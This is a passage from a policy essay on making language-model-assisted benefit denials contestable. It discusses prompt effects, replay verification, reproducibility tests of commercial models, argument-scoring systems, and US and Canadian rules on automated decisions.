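Suppose the agency adds a sentence to its prompt telling the model to trust employers, and denials rise from 20 to 23 percent of 100,000 claims, an increase of 3,000. If the effect is the same for everyone, the chance that any one denial depended on the sentence is 3 in 23, or 13 percent, so a claimant could not show that it probably changed her result. To detect the effect reliably on her own file, she would need about 2,900 runs with the sentence and as many without it. An auditor could detect it with the same number of runs by testing each of 2,900 different claims once with the sentence and once without it.

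The extra denials might also be concentrated in one group. If all 3,000 fell on 5,000 claimants whose employers disputed their accounts, their denial rate would rise by 60 percentage points, and any of them could demonstrate the effect by running the model a few dozen times. But if only 1 percent appealed, the agency would review about 30 of the extra denials, and it could pay those claimants without changing the prompt.

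Audits can also test the appeal system. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* found that auditors gave an especially high number of negative opinions on how platforms handle internal complaints. But auditors need access to the decisions themselves, because a company's reported totals can be badly wrong. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn reported about 4 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative under its terms in one of two official sources and 150,000 in the other. Audits also do not compensate people harmed by wrong decisions.

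A class action can help people who never appealed, as the one over the humanities grants did. In the nH Predict case, the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) proposes measuring the harm partly by how much customers overpaid for their insurance. If the court accepts this, a patient may not have to prove that her own denial was wrong.

But class actions are slow and uncertain. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September, almost three years after they sued, to submit expert evidence for certifying a class. In an unrelated case in March, the same court refused to certify a class because the patients had no reliable way to identify its members, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026). Identifying members would be much easier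 if an agency recorded which prompt it used for each claim.

Rane's proposed ban would remove the prompt along with the model, but officials can follow a bad instruction too. A narrower ban would let models approve claims but not deny them, much like the exception that Pasquale and Malgieri make for automatic awards. The flawed sentence would then send 3,000 more claims to officials instead of denying them. I would favour this for benefits that people live on, even though it would take more staff time and would not prevent wrong approvals.

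Kaminski and Urban are therefore correct to want an individual right to contest decisions alongside rules for whole systems, but the two have to be connected. If Hale's appeal reveals that the prompt instructed the model to accept employers' accounts, the agency should correct the prompt and reconsider everyone it denied under that prompt, including people who never appealed.

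## How can a system be built so that its decisions can be contested?

An agency can reconsider everyone it denied under a faulty prompt only if it knows which prompt it used for each claim. It has to record the prompt when it decides each claim, because it can't predict who will appeal.

### The record

For Hale's claim, the agency would need to keep five things:

| What the agency keeps | What Hale could learn from it |
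|---|---|
| The full prompt, including the instructions and the policy | Whether the agency told the model to believe employers |
| Every document the model read, including search results | That the file held her employer's statement but not her text message |
| The exact model version, the service that ran it, the settings and the random seed | Whether a replay gives the same output |
| The raw output, with any visible reasoning | What the model produced before anyone edited it |
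| Each later change and the name of the person who made it | Whether an official changed the draft or only signed it |

EU law will require some of this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the AI Act's preamble, which says that high-risk systems should be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. But such a log might show only that the model processed a claim at 10:14 and returned "deny". The EU has also postponed this duty.

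The agency should be able to prove that nobody altered the record. It can do this with a hash, a short code computed from a file. If anything in the file changes, so does the code. The safety-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) saves the model, temperature and seed for every run, but by default it keeps only hashes of the prompts and responses, to limit the data it stores. Hale needs the full text as well, because a hash can confirm that a document is the one the model read, but nobody can recover the document from it.

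*Audit Without Verification* (2026) fixed the wording of its prompts and recorded their hash before collecting data. An agency could likewise publish a hash of its standing instructions before using them, so that it couldn't later produce a milder version in court.

### Checking a replay from outside

Hale has little reason to trust an agency that checks its own replay. An outside expert with a copy of the model could repeat the run, but because of rounding, the output might not match the record exactly even if the record is accurate.

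*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a recorded output by rerunning the model with the same seed, while allowing for small rounding differences. Many programs for running language models choose each word-piece by adding a random number, fixed by the seed, to each candidate's score and picking the highest total. Suppose that after "Decision:" the scores are the natural logarithms of the probabilities, about −0.36 for "deny" and −1.20 for "approve", and the seed adds 0.20 to "deny" and 0.50 to "approve". The totals are −0.16 and −0.70, so the output must be "deny". If the record said "approve", an expert rerunning the model would find a gap of more than half a point, which is hard to explain by rounding.

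The expert computes this gap for every word-piece in the recorded output, counting it as zero where the choices agree, and averages the results. The expert can run the finished text through the copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it again. In tests on three open-weight models, over 98 percent of word-pieces matched exactly. The method could detect a heavily compressed copy of the model from about 300 word-pieces, but subtler changes took thousands. One denial letter might therefore be enough to detect a crude substitution, but detecting a small change in the settings would take many letters.

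The agency could pass this check even if it chose the seed dishonestly. If it ran Hale's file with up to three seeds and stopped at the first denial, it would get a denial 97 percent of the time instead of 70 percent, and a replay would match whichever run it kept. The agency could rule this out by calculating each seed from the claim number under a published rule.

### When the model is rented

The expert needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the makers of most leading models keep these secret. In principle, a vendor could use cryptography to prove that it ran the right model without revealing the weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that doing this for 2,000 word-pieces with a fairly small model would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

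The model's name is also a poor guide to what ran. Some companies' hosted copies of the open-weight model Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference copy on a rough measure of how they used software tools.

A customer without the model's weights can only send the same request again. Suzuki (2026) did this in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, using seven commercial models, each through two services. The models judged from public documents whether a blood glucose meter met a requirement. Each of the 14 model-service combinations received 70 prompts five times a day for two days. All 14 gave varying responses, and 12 changed at least one verdict, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Eight rejected a temperature of zero, and four accepted the setting but did not apply it.

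Claude Haiku 4.5 gave varying responses to 31 prompts in one day when accessed through Anthropic's service, but to only 2 when accessed through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts all day, then changed one or two of them the next day. A deployer that tested Gemini for a single day would have concluded that its verdicts were stable.

Through Anthropic's service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. If Hale's agency reran her claim five times and got five denials, each might rest on a different document, and rebutting one would not answer the others. The agency should therefore let her respond to the stored original explanation rather than a new one.

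Suzuki ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, on his own server and got identical responses to all 700 requests. He then built a complete system that extracts text, finds relevant passages, judges them, and checks the quotations. The system hashes the result of each stage. It reproduced all 776 assessments exactly, but moving to a different type of chip changed 34 verdicts. The hashes showed at which stage each difference began. Because the type of chip can change a verdict, the record should include it too.

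An agency that rents its model can follow *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which stores the model's output and reports how often reruns match it. The agency could then tell a claimant, for example, that the model denied the claim again in 68 of 100 reruns.

### Letting written rules decide

The agency could also use the model only to extract facts from the file into fixed fields, and then decide the claim by applying written rules to those facts. One of Hale's fields might contain "Shift before the change: nights. Source: employer's statement, paragraph 2." One rule might be that a worker has good cause if her employer changed her hours substantially and refused to change them back.

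Hale could see immediately which entry was wrong and where it came from. She could also object to the rule itself, or show that the software had applied it wrongly. The agency could compute every ground for denial, and after correcting the entry, it would need to rerun the rules only once.

Much of the risk of error moves to the extraction. If a model reads each of ten fields correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, 18 percent of files will contain at least one mistake. Not all of these mistakes would change the result, and software can catch some of them by checking that each quotation appears in the source. In Suzuki's system, this check changed 32 of the 776 assessments to "Cannot determine". The check would not have helped Hale, because the model quoted her employer's false statement accurately.

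Extraction can also hide a judgment. Hale's form and her employer's statement disagree about her shifts, so a model that enters "nights" has chosen one account over the other. The system should instead show both accounts in the field and send the conflict to an official. A yes-or-no field called "substantial change of hours" would be worse, because the model would answer the legal question that the agency had reserved for its rules.

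Written rules also reduce discretion. "Good cause" is open-ended so that officials can accept reasons nobody listed in advance, such as the closure of the only bus route to work. If the form had no field for a claimant's reason, the claimant would lose automatically unless someone could consider reasons not on the form.

Replacing the language model with another learned model makes decisions consistent but doesn't give people rules they can read. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a system that turns facts about a student into 12 numbers and passes them to a separate model, which chooses an action such as a call from a tutor. The same facts always produce the same action. The student can correct a fact, but she can hardly dispute how the system weighed it, because she can't read a rule that explains the choice.

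### Arguments with scores

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* introduces ArgEval, which can weigh competing considerations. A language model reads policy documents and writes general arguments for and against each possible decision. Each argument has a condition for when it applies and a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength. For a new case, the model extracts only the facts. Software then removes the arguments that don't apply and calculates a final score for each decision.

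Let the arguments against a decision have strengths *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. Their combined strength is

*A* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…

and the same formula gives *S* for the arguments in favour. If the decision starts with a score of *b*, its final score is

- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if the arguments in favour are stronger
- *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if the arguments against are stronger

and stays at *b* if they are equal.

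Suppose Hale's agency scores the decision to pay her, starting from 0.5, and pays if the result is above 0.5. One argument in favour, that she reports a substantial change of hours, has a strength of 0.6. Against her are the arguments that her employer's signed statement contradicts her account (0.7) and that she didn't ask for another shift (0.2). Then *A* = 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the final score is

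0.5 − 0.5 × (0.76 − 0.6) = 0.42

so she loses. Suppose she persuades the agency that employers' statements deserve only 0.4. *A* falls to 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the score becomes

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.52) = 0.54

and she wins. This is a global correction, because the agency will also use the lower score for every later claimant whose employer contradicts her.

If Hale instead uses the text message to prove that the statement is false, the agency can correct that fact in her case alone. The argument about the statement no longer applies, *A* falls to 0.2, and her score rises to 0.70. This is the better remedy for one false statement, since a lower general score would also help claimants whose employers are telling the truth. Before making a global correction, the agency should test it on past cases. After *Ledgerwood*, a US agency might also have to announce the correction as a new rule.

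The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. It built its arguments from four clinical guidelines and rated nine treatments for 360 invented patients. The correct answers came from rules that a cancer specialist had reviewed. When two language models answered directly, they matched these answers 86.3 and 87.8 percent of the time. ArgEval's versions ranged from 44.3 to 88.2 percent, so the best did about as well as the direct answers and the worst did far worse. The marking was lenient, since a score of 0.4 counted as correct for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended".

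The researchers then corrected a version with a middling match rate after looking at one patient's case. That version had ranked surgery too high because the model did not identify the patient's thalamic tumour as unsuitable for surgery. They clarified two field descriptions and adjusted the scores of the arguments about one course of radiotherapy. The match rate rose from 80.1 to 87.8 percent across all 360 patients.

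That is a large gain from one case, and it supports global correction. But the patients were combinations of only five traits, and a third of them had tumours in the thalamus, so the same mistake was bound to recur. The researchers also knew the right answers, whereas a claimant disputing a general score would have to argue for a different one without a known right answer to point to.

The base scores are the weakest part of the design. The model supplies them when asked for a number. The system's explanation accurately shows how the scores were combined, but not why an employer's statement deserves 0.7 rather than 0.4, a difference that decides Hale's case. Repeating an argument also gives it more weight. If the model lists the employer's objection twice in different words, each with a strength of 0.7, Hale's score falls from 0.42 to 0.34 without any new evidence. Before using such a system,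 an agency should have people remove duplicates and set scores they are prepared to defend.

### The 2024 workshop

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) made 17 recommendations in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, following a workshop with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. They advise agencies to plan for challenges from the start, which includes considering whether to automate at all. Agencies should keep an "off-ramp", a way to stop using a system that turns out not to be contestable enough. They should also test the system on real cases without leaving anyone in the test worse off, and make the appeal usable for people with little money, education or English. Contractors should not be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrets.

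The recommendations also address the discretion that fixed rules remove. If the legal test is "medical necessity", a person must be able to prove it on review using factors that aren't in the software.

The recommendation on reproducibility is the hardest to meet: "the same inputs must produce the same outputs at the time of challenge". None of the 14 commercial set-ups that Suzuki tested did this, so a strict reading would rule out most rented models. Under a looser reading, a stored output and an honest report of how reruns vary would be enough, and Hale could still use them to show that chance played a part.

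Landau and colleagues also advise agencies to track how often decisions are challenged, because a high rate may indicate a flaw. A low rate is weak evidence that there is no flaw, since few people appeal in any case.

An agency should notify the public before it adopts a system, so that people can object to the design before it harms anyone. It should then tell each person that an automated process decided her case in whole or in part, how it reached the decision, and what she must present to contest it. A better letter to Hale might read: "A language model drafted this decision and an official approved it. We denied your claim because your employer states that you always worked nights. If you worked days, send us a payslip, schedule or message that shows this." The letter should also list any other grounds for the denial and explain how to see the file, request a rerun and appeal.

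### What governments require

Canada's rules for federal departments come close to this on notice. Before its 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to announce prominently and in plain language that an automated system would make a decision "in whole or in part", so they would have to give notice even if an official signed the decision. After the decision, they also had to give a meaningful explanation of how and why they had reached it.

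Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire that sets a system's impact level, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that departments must also provide recourse, meaning a way to challenge a decision. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the June 2025 amendments to the directive strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials.

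US federal rules give people less. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, such as access to a government programme. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact and monitor them. Agencies must also give people access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". But the minimum practices do not require an agency to tell a person that AI helped to decide her case, or to keep a record that would allow a replay.

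Small pilot programs are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver, which Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* identifies as a new requirement. The Federation of American Scientists finds that leaving so much to each agency makes consistent implementation harder.

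The rules create no rights for the public, and they don't bind Hale's state agency. The workshop had proposed that federal officials use their oversight of state-run programmes to require contestability there too, which would have covered her claim.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a later memo from the Office of Personnel Management, defines what an official must do for a hiring decision to count as her own. A model may extract and summarise an applicant's qualifications, with references to the documents. This use is generally not high-impact if the official then reviews the whole record and bases her decision on it, but it is high-impact if she only repeats the model's reasons without checking them against the application.

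This is a good test because it depends on what the official did, not on whether she signed. But the agency applies the test to itself, and if it finds that a system isn't high-impact, it doesn't have to follow the minimum practices for that system. An applicant who suspects that nobody read her file would need the record to prove it. The memo does require each hiring action to remain documented and auditable.

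The workshop also wanted contracts to require contestability. The government has shown it can quickly add contract terms for language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to address those principles in their contracts and to let staff report outputs that violate them. A similar clause could require vendors to identify the exact model version and keep it available until the time for appeals has passed.

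### The price

Suzuki's test on his own server took 18 percent longer when the output had to repeat exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes how LLM-42 applies a slower, repeatable method only to selected requests, so the extra time depends on how many are selected. An agency would have to select every benefits decision but could leave out routine emails. ArgEval can even save computing, since its most demanding version generated less than half as much text as the less demanding of the two models that answered directly. The staff who write rules, check fields and defend scores cost more than the computing.

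Privacy is harder to reconcile with contestability. A complete record of Hale's claim would contain details about her child, her finances and her employer, and the agency would have to protect it for years. If the agency deleted the whole record when her time to appeal ran out, it could not reconsider her claim if it later discovered a flaw. It could partly solve this by permanently keeping the standing instructions, which contain no personal data, and a list of the claims decided under each version. It could then at least find the people it should invite to reapply.

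The more accurate model may also be one the agency can't replay. Suppose a rented model would be wrong on 5 percent of 100,000 claims, and a model the agency can run itself would be wrong on 7 percent. Choosing the second would produce 2,000 more wrong decisions, and if only 1 percent of people appeal, even perfect replays would correct very few of them. The agency should probably rent the more accurate model, store everything it can, and test disputed decisions with repeated runs while the model is still available. If the two models were equally accurate, it should choose the one it can replay.
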